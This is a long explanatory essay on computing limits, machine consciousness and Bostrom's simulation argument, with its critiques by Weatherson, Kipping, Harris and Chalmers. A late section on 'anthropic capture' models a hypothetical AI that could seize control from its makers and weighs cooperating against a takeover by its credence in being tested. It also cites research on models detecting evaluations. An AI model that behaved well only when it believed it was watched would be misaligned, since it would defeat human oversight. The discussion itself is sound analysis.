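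3.8 × 10²⁰ W × 10¹³ FLOP/J = 3.8 × 10³³ FLOP/s

Eight billion brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each come to 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, so the machines would have about 480 million times humanity's total. With Carlsmith's upper figure of 10¹⁷ the ratio is about 5 million, and with his lower figure of 10¹³ it is about 50 billion. Musk's "million times" holds for any estimate below roughly 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s per brain. Reaching that ratio would require building the collectors, but no improvement in chips.

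Musk is probably right if a population's intelligence is the sum of its brains' FLOP/s, but his claim depends on that definition. The world's population has more than tripled since 1950, and by the same measure so has humanity's intelligence, although few people would describe the change that way. A larger population does more thinking in total, but whether it can solve harder problems depends on how its members divide the work, what they already know, and which problems they face.

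Kurzweil made the same step in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated the combined capacity of all living human brains at about 10²⁶ calculations per second and expected the world, by the mid-2040s, to produce a billion times that much computing capacity every year. He expected profound and disruptive change at that point, which he called the singularity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* sets out the argument with page references and finds it unclear why the change should come at a billion times human capacity, given that Kurzweil expected yearly production to match humanity's capacity in the early 2030s. A ratio of computing totals can't set that threshold, because it doesn't show what the extra computing can do.

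Kurzweil wrote that software was "even more critical" than hardware. He expected it to come from studying the brain, where scanning resolution and the size of databases were doubling every year. AI Impacts notes that he never put this progress on the same timescale as the hardware, so he did not show that the software would be ready in time.

### More minds, faster minds and better minds

A fixed amount of computing can run many minds at human speed or fewer minds at higher speed. If a brain costs B FLOP/s and the computer does N, then

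n × s = N / B

where n is the number of minds and s is how many times faster than a person each one thinks. With N at 10⁴⁶ and B at 10¹⁵, the computer could run 10³¹ minds at normal speed, or 10²⁵ minds that each think a million times faster than a person.

These are useful for different things. Extra minds help when a job splits into parts that they can do separately. If a fraction f of the work has to happen in sequence, with each step waiting for the last, then n workers finish at most

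1 / (f + (1 − f)/n)

times sooner than one worker would. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. If 1% of a project is sequential, 10³¹ minds finish it no more than 100 times faster than one mind. The figure for a very large n is almost entirely a fact about the project.

Faster minds can finish the sequential part sooner. At a million times human speed, a thousand years of thought takes less than nine hours. But each such mind would have to fit within 30 metres because of signal delay, and at 10¹³ FLOP per joule it would use 100 megawatts. It would also have to wait for processes outside it. A medical trial that follows patients for five years would still take five years, or five million years of the mind's subjective time.

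The formula has no term for better minds, the kind that have ideas a person would never have at any speed. People who expect such minds from cosmic-scale computing are usually thinking of training, in which a computer adjusts a system's internal numbers over a great many examples until the system performs well. Training takes far more computation than running the finished system. One image-recognition network that Carlsmith mentions uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much.

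In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) used the brain to estimate how much computing AI training and research would require. A person lives about a billion seconds by age 30, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s does about 10²⁴ FLOP in that time. That should be enough to train a system with human abilities, given a learning method as good as the brain's. Evolution found the brain's method by trial and error. Erdil concludes that a similar search would take far less than 10⁴⁵ FLOP, based on thermodynamic limits on how much useful computing evolution could have done.

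The star-powered computer would do 10⁴⁵ FLOP in a tenth of a second. This is the best reason to think that computing on such a scale could produce minds at least as good as ours even if nobody understood how to design them. The argument has a gap, because evolution tested animals in a world that already existed, while a computer repeating the search would have to simulate enough weather, predators and food to tell good brains from bad ones. Erdil's limit also applies only to finding something as good as a human brain. It doesn't indicate how much more computing would be needed to find something ten times better, or what "ten times better" would mean.

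### Searching and learning

Computing helps least when the only way to solve a problem is to try every possibility. A string of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so a computer that can check N of them can search at most log₂ N bits. A computer at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s is 30 orders of magnitude slower than the star-powered one. The extra 30 orders of magnitude are worth

30 × log₂ 10 ≈ 100 bits

If the slower machine could only just break a 60-bit key by trying every possibility, the faster one could break a 160-bit key in the same time. Many encryption systems already use 256-bit keys. A star-powered computer that checked one key per operation for ten billion years would try only about one 30-trillionth of the possible 256-bit keys.

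Planning delivery routes is similar. A computer that can just manage to compare every possible order of 20 stops could handle only 40 stops if it were 10³⁰ times faster.

Few people plan routes by checking every possibility, and the reply to the search example is that intelligence consists largely of avoiding such exhaustive searches. Mathematicians have found provably shortest routes through tens of thousands of points with methods that rule out huge groups of bad routes at once. Go has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, far more than a computer powered by any star could check. DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player after about 5 million games against itself. It learned which positions were promising and examined few others.

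Current AI shows that extra computing can produce this kind of learning. Erdil points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could do then, which did not include answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics. Larger training runs and better algorithms made all of these possible, and language models' results in mathematics jumped again when developers let them use more computing while working on an answer. Language models' average prediction error has also tended to fall by a similar fraction with each tenfold increase in training computing.

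This is good evidence against the idea that AI must search blindly, but it doesn't mean that ability grows in proportion to computing. If each step of progress requires ten times as much computing, a millionfold increase provides six steps. Those steps may be large, as they have been in the past. Nobody has tested whether the pattern holds for another 20 or 30 orders of magnitude, and the supply of useful data or the limits of the learning method could end it much earlier.

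Some problems also have little structure to learn. Encryption keys are an extreme case, because their designers try to remove it. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) describes another case, in which a process can follow simple rules and still have no shortcut, so that the only way to know its state after a billion steps is to carry out every step. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls this computational irreducibility. How much better a star-powered mind would be at science or engineering depends on how many of the remaining problems are like Go and how many are like an encryption key, and nobody knows the proportions.

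### Whether a simulated brain has experiences

Everything so far has been about what machines can do. Carlsmith defines the tasks he considers as relationships between inputs and outputs, such as reading a description of a software problem and writing code that solves it within an hour. A machine that does this is capable whether or not it feels anything. Most forecasts about AI depend only on capability, and so does Musk's claim if "intelligence" means the ability to solve problems. Consciousness matters when somebody counts the machine's minds as people, for example to argue that we might be among them or that their happiness is a reason to create them.

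Functionalists think a machine could be conscious because they define a mental state by the role it plays. Pain, on this view, is the state that injury causes and that in turn causes distress, avoidance and a wish for it to stop. If only the role matters, a mental state can occur in any material that can support that role, which is the thesis of substrate independence. Fitz starts from a strong version in which consciousness is a "substrate-free functional property" of certain computing systems. Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that a computer would have experiences if it copied the brain's processing in fine enough detail, such as synapse by synapse.

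The philosopher David Chalmers argued for substrate independence in 1995 with a story much like Moravec's story of the robot surgeon. In it, someone replaces your neurons one at a time with chips that respond to every signal exactly as the neurons did. Your behaviour can't change, because every part sends the same signals as before. If your experience faded along the way, at some stage you would see only a pale pink and sincerely report bright red. Chalmers also imagined a switch between a neural circuit and its silicon copy. If the two produced different experiences, flipping the switch back and forth would change the colours you see, and you would never notice. He thought it far more plausible that experience stays the same.

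The argument depends on the assumptions that a chip could copy everything relevant about a neuron, including its chemistry, and that a rational person could not be so wrong about their own experience. A critic can reject either one. For example, someone who thinks that neurons produce experience may accept that a person with silicon parts would be wrong in this way.

John Searle's Chinese Room thought experiment, from 1980, is an argument against inferring a mind from computation. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and uses a rulebook to answer incoming Chinese symbols with other Chinese symbols. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese. The man doesn't, and Searle concluded that following formal rules never amounts to understanding. A related argument is that a simulated brain is no more conscious than simulated water is wet.

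The neuroscientist Anil Seth takes a more specific view, biological naturalism, according to which consciousness may depend on processes in living brains, such as metabolism and self-maintenance. A digital simulation would represent these processes without carrying them out.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, defend functionalism but give up some of its earlier claims. They agree that a system is not conscious merely because an observer can describe it as running the right program. Otherwise a rock might qualify, since somebody could match its changing physical states to the steps of any computation. They also think producing the right outputs is not enough for consciousness.

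Their example is a machine with two internal switches, x and y, and an input u, each of which is 0 or 1. At every step, x takes the old value of y, while y becomes 1 if exactly one of the old x and u was 1, and 0 otherwise. The output is x. An engineer could build this machine with two memory cells that are overwritten at each step, with a long chain of logic gates that has a separate pair of parts for each time step, or with a table that lists the correct output for every possible history of inputs. All three give the same outputs for inputs up to the chain's length.

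Suppose an experimenter reaches inside each machine and holds y at 1. In the machine with memory cells, this means fixing a single part, and everything the machine does afterwards changes accordingly. The chain has no single part that is y, so the experimenter would have to fix a different part for every step. The table has no part that represents y at any step. If consciousness depends on internal organisation, the three machines could differ in consciousness despite behaving identically. Kanai and Ma leave open whether this kind of organisation matters.

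Their main conclusion is that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal organisation, then a computer with the same organisation as a conscious brain is conscious too, even if we call it a simulation. They acknowledge that this follows almost directly from their definitions. They don't claim that present AI systems have the right organisation, or that every simulation of a brain would. They ask critics to name the part of a brain's organisation that a simulation would lack.

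This argument deals well with the comparison to wet water, which shows only that a simulation differs from the original in some respects, but it is less effective against Seth. Kanai and Ma accept that if metabolism is essential, a digital simulation without one fails, and they ask why it would be essential. That is a fair question, but a biological naturalist can ask why organisation alone should be sufficient, which Kanai and Ma's theorem assumes.

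Supporters of integrated information theory hold that consciousness depends on how strongly a system's physical parts affect one another as a whole. An ordinary digital computer can behave exactly like another system even though its physical parts affect one another in a completely different way, so on this theory it would not share the other system's experience. Kanai and Ma reply that the theory's supporters impose the choice of hardware components as the relevant parts from outside, and that the system's own organisation might define larger ones. The dispute is then about whether a system can be conscious at only one level of detail, as the theory requires, or at several.

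A functionalist who accepts Kanai and Ma's standard also has to reconsider how much computation a brain requires. Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴ operations per second is for programs that imitate the outward behaviour of groups of neurons, and such a program could match a brain's abilities without sharing its internal organisation. Detailed emulation is a safer basis for counting conscious minds. At Sandberg and Bostrom's 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ FLOP/s per emulation, the star-powered computer could run between 10²¹ and 10²⁸ of them. For Searle the number of minds would be zero however fast the computer ran, even if its programs gave good answers in Chinese.

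## The simulation argument

A star-powered computer could emulate far more minds than there have ever been people, even if each brain takes 10²⁵ FLOP/s. In his 2003 paper, Bostrom asked what would follow if advanced civilisations built much smaller, planet-sized computers and used some of their capacity to simulate their own past. He argued that at least one of three propositions is true, which is a weaker claim than the one people often attribute to him, that we are probably living in a simulation. Most of his argument is arithmetic that a reader can check.

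### The cost of replaying history

Bostrom assumes a modest form of substrate independence and argues that a technologically mature civilisation would have the computing power to emulate a very large number of brains in enough detail to make them conscious.

He calls a simulation of the entire mental history of humankind an ancestor-simulation. To estimate its cost, he multiplies the number of people who have ever lived by the length of a life and the speed of a brain:

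100 billion people × 50 years × 30 million seconds per year × 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second

He gives the total as 10³³ to 10³⁶ operations. The product is about ten times larger, 1.5 × 10³⁴ to 1.5 × 10³⁷. The error doesn't matter much, because a planet-sized computer running at 10⁴² operations per second would perform even 1.5 × 10³⁷ operations in 15 millionths of a second.

Simulating the world around the people takes computing power beyond what their brains need. Bostrom thinks simulating the whole universe down to the quantum level is infeasible, and that nobody would need to. A simulator could leave out the inside of the Earth, store distant stars in compressed form and generate microscopic detail when somebody looked through a microscope. If a simulated person noticed an error, the simulator could edit their memory, or go back a few seconds and run the scene again. Computers are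 harder to fake, because people depend on their unseen parts and can check the results, so the simulation might have to simulate each one down to its individual logic elements. Bostrom considered this extra computation negligible in 2003, but noted it might eventually exceed the computation needed for the brains as people build more and faster machines.

A civilisation that used one millionth of a planet-sized computer could finish about two million ancestor-simulations a year, even if simulating each brain took 10¹⁷ operations per second. But at 10²⁵ operations per second, the highest of the three emulation figures from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 workshop, each simulation would take 48 years with the same computing power.

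### The formula

The formula for the share of people who live in simulations has four symbols:

- f_sim is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- f_P is the fraction of civilisations at a human level of technology that survive to reach the posthuman stage, at which they have most of the technology that physics allows.
- f_I is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor-simulations, or that contain some individuals with both the interest and the resources.
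- N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

Suppose an average of H people live in a civilisation before it becomes posthuman. Each ancestor-simulation then contains H simulated people. For every civilisation there are H real people and, on average, f_P × f_I × N × H simulated ones. H cancels when we divide the simulated people by the total, which leaves

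f_sim = f_P f_I N / (f_P f_I N + 1)

The product f_P f_I N is the average number of simulated histories for each real one. If one civilisation in a hundred reaches the posthuman stage, one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, and each interested civilisation runs a million, the product is 0.01 × 0.01 × 10⁶ = 100. So f_sim is 100/101, or about 0.99.

| f_P | f_I | N | Simulated histories per real one | f_sim |
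|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁶ | 100 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10⁴ | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁶ | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 10⁻⁶ | 10¹² | 10,000 | 0.9999 |
| any | 0 | any | 0 | 0 |

The result no longer holds once the product falls well below 1. A fraction such as f_I can be tiny without making f_sim small if N is large enough to compensate. If only one posthuman civilisation in a million is interested in running simulations, almost nobody lives in a simulation when N is a thousand, and almost everybody does when N is a trillion.

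Bostrom argues that N would be enormous because the computers are so powerful. In that case f_sim can stay away from 1 only if f_P or f_I is extremely small, so at least one of these propositions is true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our level reaches the posthuman stage.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation is interested in running ancestor-simulations.
3. Almost all people with our kind of experiences live in simulations.

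Bostrom's abstract describes the first possibility as the human species going extinct. The condition that f_P is close to zero is broader, since it would also hold if most civilisations survived but never developed the technology.

The second proposition requires posthuman civilisations to be remarkably alike. Nearly all of them would have to ban ancestor-simulations effectively, perhaps because they thought them immoral, or nearly all of their members would have to lose interest in running them. Bostrom can imagine them losing interest, since simulated history might teach posthuman scientists nothing, and those who wanted entertainment could get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the reward centres of the brain. But he points out that many people today would run such simulations if they had the means.

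It is fairly common to expect our descendants to have vast computing power and use it to simulate people like us, while taking for granted that we are not simulated ourselves. If Bostrom's premises are right, anyone who thinks this has to give up one of these beliefs.

### From a fraction to a credence

f_sim describes a population. To reach a conclusion about yourself, you need what Bostrom calls a bland indifference principle:

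Cr(SIM | f_sim = x) = x

Cr stands for credence and SIM for the claim that you live in a simulation. If you knew that a fraction x of all people with human-type experiences were simulated, and had no information about whether you were one of them, your credence that you were simulated should be x. The same reasoning applies in Bostrom's example, where a fraction x of people carry a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effect and you don't know whether you are one of them.

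Bostrom supports the principle with a bet. Suppose that 99% of people live in simulations, that everybody knows this, and that everybody bets on whether they are simulated. If they all follow the principle and bet that they are simulated, 99% of them win, but if they all bet that they are real, only 1% do. He also asks the reader to imagine the simulated share rising from 98% to 99%, 99.9%, 99.9999% and so on. At 100%, you could deduce that you were simulated. He finds it plausible that your credence should approach certainty as the share approaches 100%, rather than stay near zero until the last real person disappears.

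The indifference principle covers only uncertainty about which observer you are. It doesn't justify giving two theories about the world equal credence just because you can't choose between them. Bostrom also distinguishes it from the Doomsday argument, which treats each of us as a random sample from everyone who will ever live and infers that humanity probably doesn't have a very long future. The Doomsday argument requires you to disregard your knowledge of roughly when you live, whereas the indifference principle applies only where you have no relevant information.

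A frequent objection, which took up much of Bostrom's 2019 conversation on Joe Rogan's podcast, is that we might be early, with all the simulations still to come. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) agrees that we might be, but replies that simulated people can't tell that they aren't early. If everyone with experiences like ours guessed that they came before the simulations, nearly all of them would be wrong.

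Nobody knows what f_sim is, so a person's credence that they live in a simulation should be the average of its possible values, weighted by their probabilities. Someone who gives a third of their credence to each of the three propositions, and treats them as exclusive, thinks f_sim is close to 0 with probability two thirds and close to 1 with probability one third. Their credence that they live in a simulation should therefore be about one third.

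### A gap in the count

H cancelled out of the formula only because the calculation used one average population for every civilisation. Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, reported that this was a mistake, because civilisations that go on to run simulations might have had far fewer people in their early history than civilisations that never do.

Imagine a universe with just two civilisations. One has a trillion members over its lifetime and never becomes posthuman. The other becomes posthuman after a billion people have lived, then runs 100 ancestor-simulations of a billion people each. In the formula, f_P is 0.5, f_I is 1 and N is 100, which makes f_sim 0.98. But there are 100 billion simulated people and just over a trillion real ones, so the true fraction of people who are simulated is about 9%.

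A version without the mistake needs one more symbol. Let s be the fraction of all civilisations that run simulations, which is f_P × f_I, and let r be the average early population of the others divided by that of the civilisations that run them. Then

f_sim = sN / (sN + s + (1 − s)r)

When r is 1, this reduces to Bostrom's original formula. If s is one in ten thousand and N is a million, f_sim is 0.99 when r is 1 and 0.0001 when r is a million. Raising N to a trillion brings f_sim back to 0.99 even when r is a million.

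One of the two repairs that Bostrom and Kulczycki propose is therefore to assume that r is not astronomically large. They show that an upper limit of a million is enough. About 100 billion people have lived on Earth so far. If that is typical of civilisations that run simulations, then those that don't would need an average of more than 10¹⁷ people each for r to exceed a million. To reach that number, a civilisation with 20 billion people alive at a time would have to survive for about five million generations, or 100 million years, without developing advanced technology.

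Their other repair uses what we know about our place in history. They rank everyone by how close their birth was to the invention of the first one-megahertz processor. Your rank might be one billion. Any history, real or simulated, contains at most one person with that rank, so a civilisation that never runs simulations contributes only one such person, however long it lasts. Most people with your rank therefore live in simulations if most histories that reach the computer age are simulated.

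This repair doesn't need an assumption about how long civilisations last, but it fails if some further fact shows that we are not simulated. Bostrom and Kulczycki know of no such fact, but they give a hypothetical example. Suppose we had reason to believe that every civilisation that runs simulations starts within a year of building its first one-megahertz processor, and shuts down any simulated world that doesn't start running simulations within a few years of building its own. We built our first such processor several decades ago, and we haven't run such simulations or been shut down, so we would have evidence that we are not in a simulation.

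In an unpublished draft, Wehr (2017) claims that both repaired arguments still contain errors, which he found when he tried to write the arguments in formal logic. He thinks the errors can be fixed, but that vague phrases such as "extremely small" make the results sound more impressive than they are. As the table above shows, one in a million is an extremely small fraction, but whether it is small enough depends on N.

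### Whether you have to follow the odds

In *Are You a Sim?*, published the same year as Bostrom's paper, Weatherson accepts nearly all of Bostrom's argument up to the indifference principle. He thinks simulated people will probably outnumber real ones by a wide margin, but denies that this obliges anybody to believe they are simulated.

Bostrom's principle seems to rely on a general rule that your credence in having any property should match how common the property is, unless you know whether you have it. Weatherson's main example is a property he invents to break this rule. He imagines a woman who spent last night drinking beer, watching baseball and listening to bootleg recordings of the Go-Betweens while she thought about the simulation argument, and who then stubbed her toe. Almost certainly nobody else has had an evening like it. He defines a "suman" as either a real human who has had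 that evening or a simulated person who has not.

Suppose she knows that 90% of people are simulated. Hardly anyone had her evening, so about 90% of people are sumans too. If she applies the rule to both properties, her credence is 0.9 that she is simulated and 0.9 that she is a suman, so her credence that she is both must be at least 0.8. But a simulated suman, by definition, has not had that evening, so she must be at least 80% confident that something she clearly remembers never happened.

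The rule therefore needs an exception for sumans, and Weatherson argues that no purely logical restriction will exclude "suman" but keep "simulated". He also finds no good argument that ordinary evidence has no bearing on whether we are simulated. Some philosophers think that a person who sees a dagger has different evidence from a simulated person who seems to see one, even if the two experiences feel identical. Others think your evidence includes the stimulation of your eyes, and a simulated person has no eyes. On either view, a real human has evidence of being real. Weatherson concludes that someone can know that most people like them are simulated and still be confident of being human without breaking any rule of rationality.

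Bostrom's web page *The Simulation Argument* summarises his 2005 reply, in which he says that Weatherson misread the principle and ignored the arguments for it. The betting argument does provide a distinction of the kind Weatherson asks for. Suppose each person defines "suman" by an evening that only they have had. If everyone bets that they are a suman, only the real humans win, and 90% of the bets lose. If everyone bets that they are simulated, 90% win. So following the odds works for bets on being simulated but not for bets on being a suman.

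Someone who agrees with Weatherson can answer that a policy's success rate across a population doesn't determine what one member should believe, particularly if the real humans have better evidence than the simulated ones. The simulation argument can't settle this dispute, which is about what counts as evidence. But anyone who thinks that two people with identical experiences have identical evidence will find Bostrom's principle hard to reject.

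### How likely each proposition is

The argument leaves open how to divide one's credence among the three propositions. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, Kipping (2020), an astronomer at Columbia University, tried to calculate the probability of the simulation hypothesis while accounting for this uncertainty. Since no simulations exist if civilisations never become able to run such simulations or choose not to, he combined these two propositions into one hypothesis and compared it with the alternative that some civilisation does run them.

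If nobody runs simulations, we certainly live in base reality, the one world that isn't simulated. If somebody does, and there are N_sim simulated worlds, the chance that ours is the base reality is 1/(N_sim + 1). With p as the probability that somebody runs them, the average is

Cr(base) = p / (N_sim + 1) + (1 − p)

Kipping set p to one half. The result is a half plus 1/(2(N_sim + 1)), which for a million simulated worlds is 0.5000005. He concluded that the probability that we live in a simulation is always slightly below 50%. (A sentence in his discussion has this the wrong way round and gives base reality the smaller share.)

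If there are many simulated worlds, the probability that we live in one is practically equal to p, the prior probability of the simulation hypothesis. Kipping got a half because he spread credence evenly over two hypotheses. Somebody equally ignorant who spread it evenly over Bostrom's three propositions would get a third. Kipping acknowledges that even odds might be too generous to the simulation hypothesis, because it is much more complicated than the alternative.

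He also assumes that your existence is equally likely whether there is one inhabited world or a million. Some philosophers reject that assumption and treat your existence as evidence that there are many observers. On their view, someone who started with even odds would end up nearly certain that we live in a simulation.

Kipping's calculation is nevertheless a good answer to people who count simulated worlds and forget that there may be none. It also makes precise Bostrom's claim that we would have to revise our beliefs drastically if we ever ran such simulations ourselves. Suppose the base civilisation runs 1,000 simulated worlds, and each of those runs 1,000 more, which have too little computing power to run any. Of the 1,001,001 worlds in all, 1,001 run simulations. If we ran simulations, the hypothesis that nobody does would be false, and our chance of being in base reality would drop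 from about a half to 1 in 1,001.

In this example, 99.9% of the worlds are at the bottom of the hierarchy, where nobody can build a simulation with conscious inhabitants. The physicist Sean Carroll has pointed out that this is awkward, because the argument starts from the assumption that such simulations are possible and ends with the conclusion that we probably live in a world where they aren't. Kipping replies that people at the bottom could still make very detailed simulations without conscious inhabitants, and could reasonably wonder whether somebody with more computing power had made simulations with conscious ones.

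Harris argues in *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* that we should give most of our credence to the proposition that posthuman civilisations don't run ancestor-simulations. The computers in base reality are finite, and every simulation within a simulation draws on them. If a simulated civilisation starts simulating people, it may overload the system, or the people who run its world may shut that world down to protect themselves. Even if its own simulations cause no trouble, the people in them may create more, and so on until one of these things happens. So any civilisation that isn't sure it lives in base reality has a strong motive not to start. Harris thinks advanced civilisations would recognise the danger, since they couldn't have survived so long if they ignored threats to their existence. Each of them can also avoid it by acting alone, whereas countries have to tackle climate change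 together.

Bostrom replies on his web page that the convergence would have to be very strong. If a tiny fraction of civilisations cared more about simulations than about the risk, or a few individuals ran them against everyone else's interests, most people like us could still be simulated. The formula supports him if N is large. Suppose f_P is 0.01 and only one posthuman civilisation in a million ignores the danger. If each of those civilisations runs a million simulations, f_sim is 1%, which is what Harris needs. If each runs a trillion, f_sim is 99.99%. A single planet-sized computer working full time could run a trillion ancestor-simulations in about six months.

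Harris's argument is also unstable. If every civilisation abstained, there would be hardly any simulations, and a civilisation that knew this would have little reason to suspect it was in one, and so would lose its motive for abstaining. Harris credits the philosopher Preston Greene with a similar observation, that how willing we are to create simulations affects how likely we are to be in one. Harris's argument gives some reason to think abstention more likely, but not enough to expect it to be nearly universal.

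Harris adds that running a simulation successfully might be evidence that you are not in one. This is compatible with what Bostrom and Kipping argue. In the example with 1,001,001 worlds, someone already certain that such simulations exist would start with a 1 in 1,001,001 chance of being in base reality. Success would rule out the million worlds at the bottom and raise that chance to 1 in 1,001. For someone who had doubted that such simulations exist, success would also remove the doubt, which would matter much more.

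### What Bostrom believes and what people say he believes

In 2003 Bostrom wrote that it seemed sensible to divide one's credence "roughly evenly" among the three propositions. Harris reports that Bostrom put the simulation hypothesis at about 20% in 2005, and that David Chalmers put it at about 25% in his book *Reality+* (2022). In his FAQ, Bostrom now gives it a "substantial probability" and declines to name a number, partly because a number would look more precise than it is. He says that people often accept the argument and then find one proposition obviously true, but disagree about which one, and that many if not all of them are overconfident.

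Popular versions of the argument usually leave out the propositions about technology and interest. Kipping quotes Musk as saying in 2016 that there is "a billion to one chance" that we live in base reality, and he cites headlines from 2018 and 2020 to the effect that we probably live in a simulation. To be that confident, Musk would need to put the probability that almost no civilisation reaches the posthuman stage, or that almost none is interested, at less than one in a billion. His figure is at best an estimate of f_sim for a universe in which both propositions are already known to be false.

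Bostrom offers famous people a separate reason to suspect they are simulated. Simulators might run partial simulations in which a few notable figures have full experiences and everyone else is a simple imitation without consciousness. If there were enough of these, an unusually large share of all human experience would belong to people like Musk. According to Bostrom's 2003 paper, simulations of a single person would have to outnumber ancestor-simulations by about 100 billion to one before most simulated people lived in them.

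### Whether a simulated world would be real

Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, defends a broader version of the argument, in which either there are "sim blockers" or we are probably simulated. A sim blocker is anything that would prevent simulated people from outnumbering real ones. Sim blockers include the obstacles in Bostrom's propositions about technology and interest, as well as others, such as the possibility that no simulated person could be conscious. This version makes the dispute over consciousness explicit, whereas Bostrom assumed that simulated people could be conscious.

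Chalmers uses the simulation argument to answer the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who doubts that simulated brains could be conscious and asks why anybody would want to simulate whole worlds. Chalmers replies that simulators would have the same reasons people have today, including science, engineering and prediction. For example, a physicist could learn about possible laws of nature by simulating universes that obey different ones. He also argues that doubt isn't enough to dismiss the simulation hypothesis. Suppose somebody gives a 10% credence to conscious simulated people being possible, and 10% to anybody creating them in large numbers. If the two are independent, that person should have about a 1% credence that most people like us are simulated, which is small but not negligible.

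David Chalmers is best known in this debate for simulation realism, the view that a simulated world would be real. On his view, if we lived in a complete and accurate simulation, there would still be tables, trees and other people, and most of what we believe about them would be true. We would be wrong only about what they are ultimately made of, since everything would consist of processes in a computer. Life in such a world could be roughly as good as life outside it. Simulation realism also helps answer Birch's objection, in *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, that the simulation argument depends on scientific beliefs which its own conclusion would undermine. The objection is somewhat weaker if most of our beliefs would remain true, although whether our physics applies to the simulators is a separate question.

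Simulation realism is much less comforting if the simulation is incomplete. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines one that contains a single city. Anybody who leaves stops existing at the edge and reappears later with false memories of a trip. Chalmers replies that something has to generate those memories. If somebody in New York remembers a long video call with a friend in California, the obvious way to generate the friend's half of the conversation is to simulate the friend. The friend remembers other people too, so a convincing city soon needs most of the Earth. This argument works well against a simulation of modern New York that lasts for years, but less well against one that lasts a few minutes while its only inhabitant wakes up, and Chalmers accepts that we sometimes can't rule that out. The philosopher Susan Schneider raises the possibility that superintelligent AIs might build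 simulations partly to deceive the people inside. Chalmers thinks cases like these could make many of our beliefs false, but not nearly all of them.

### An AI that thinks it may be in a simulation

Bostrom's 2003 paper ends by suggesting that if nobody can be sure of living at the lowest level of reality, everybody has to consider that they may have simulators who will reward or punish them. This gives everybody some reason to behave well, even the original civilisation, which has no simulators. In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applied the idea to AI under the name "anthropic capture". "Anthropic" here refers to reasoning from one's own position as an observer, not to the company.

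Imagine an AI that is capable enough to take control of the world from the people who made it. It thinks it may be in a simulation whose operators are watching to see whether it cooperates, and who will give it something it values if it does. Let q be its credence in this. Let G be the value to the AI of taking control in the real world, g the value of cooperating there, and R the value of the reward. If taking control of a simulated world is worth nothing to the AI, it does better to cooperate when

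qR + (1 − q)g > (1 − q)G

which is the same as

q / (1 − q) > (G − g) / R

The threshold depends heavily on what the AI wants. Suppose a modest share of the world's resources would satisfy its goals almost completely, so that G is 1 and g is 0.99. If R is also 1, any credence above about 1% makes it cooperate. But suppose it values every extra unit of resources equally and would get almost nothing by cooperating, so that g is close to 0. With R at 1, it needs a credence above 50%. If the operators can offer only a thousandth of what the real world would give it, it needs more than 99.9%.

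Anthropic capture can work even if no simulation exists, because the AI is responding to its own uncertainty about whether it is in one. That makes it a safeguard that takes few resources, but also an unreliable one. The AI has to believe that the simulators would reward cooperation. If it thought they were equally likely to reward a takeover, the two possibilities would cancel out. An AI that reasoned as Weatherson does could also be confident that it was not in a simulation, even if it knew that most systems like it were.

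In one respect the argument has better evidence behind it when applied to AI systems than to people. Nobody has observed an ancestor-simulation, so f_P, f_I and N are guesses. But developers routinely run AI systems in artificial test environments, with invented users and imitation company networks, to see how they behave before release. An AI system could therefore consider whether its surroundings were artificial without assuming anything about posthuman civilisations, and it would not need to be conscious to do so. If 99 out of every 100 situations that looked like its present one were tests, and it had no way to tell which, the indifference principle would give a credence of 0.99 that this one was a test.

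The principle doesn't apply if the system has evidence about which situation it is in, and researchers can measure whether it does. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) found that leading models could tell records of tests from records of ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people could.

Bostrom has since suggested that simulations also matter for how people should build advanced AI. His web page summarises a 2024 manuscript, *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, which argues that simulators or other very powerful beings may already have norms, and that we may have moral and prudential reasons to create a superintelligence that would respect them. Here people's beliefs about simulators shape the AI they build, whereas in anthropic capture the AI's beliefs about simulators protect the people who built it. The newer argument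 requires much more speculation, since we would have to guess what beings nobody has observed would want. In his FAQ, Bostrom advises people to live roughly as they would if they were not in a simulation, including brushing their teeth and getting enough sleep.

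## What physics and logic can say about whether the universe is simulated

Bostrom's argument relies on counting people, not on experiments. Several physicists and logicians have tried to settle the question more directly, with arguments that would establish different things if they were sound. A calculation of the computing resources required could show that simulators who live under our laws of physics can't produce a world like ours, but it would not apply to simulators with different physics. A proof that nature does something no computer can do would rule out every simulation on a digital computer, whoever ran it. A physical trace of the simulating machinery would be evidence that we are simulated, but failing to find one would be evidence only against simulations that leave traces.

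### The cost of a simulated Earth

In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, Vazza (2025) calculated the energy needed for three simulations, assuming that the simulators' universe works like ours. He used the Bekenstein bound to find the most bits a region could contain, then multiplied by Landauer's minimum energy per bit at 2.7 K.

| Simulation | Finest detail | Bits | Energy to write them once | Comparison |
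|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ | 8.9 × 10¹⁰¹ J | 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ m | 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ | 2.6 × 10⁵² J | The mass of about 150,000 suns, converted entirely to energy |
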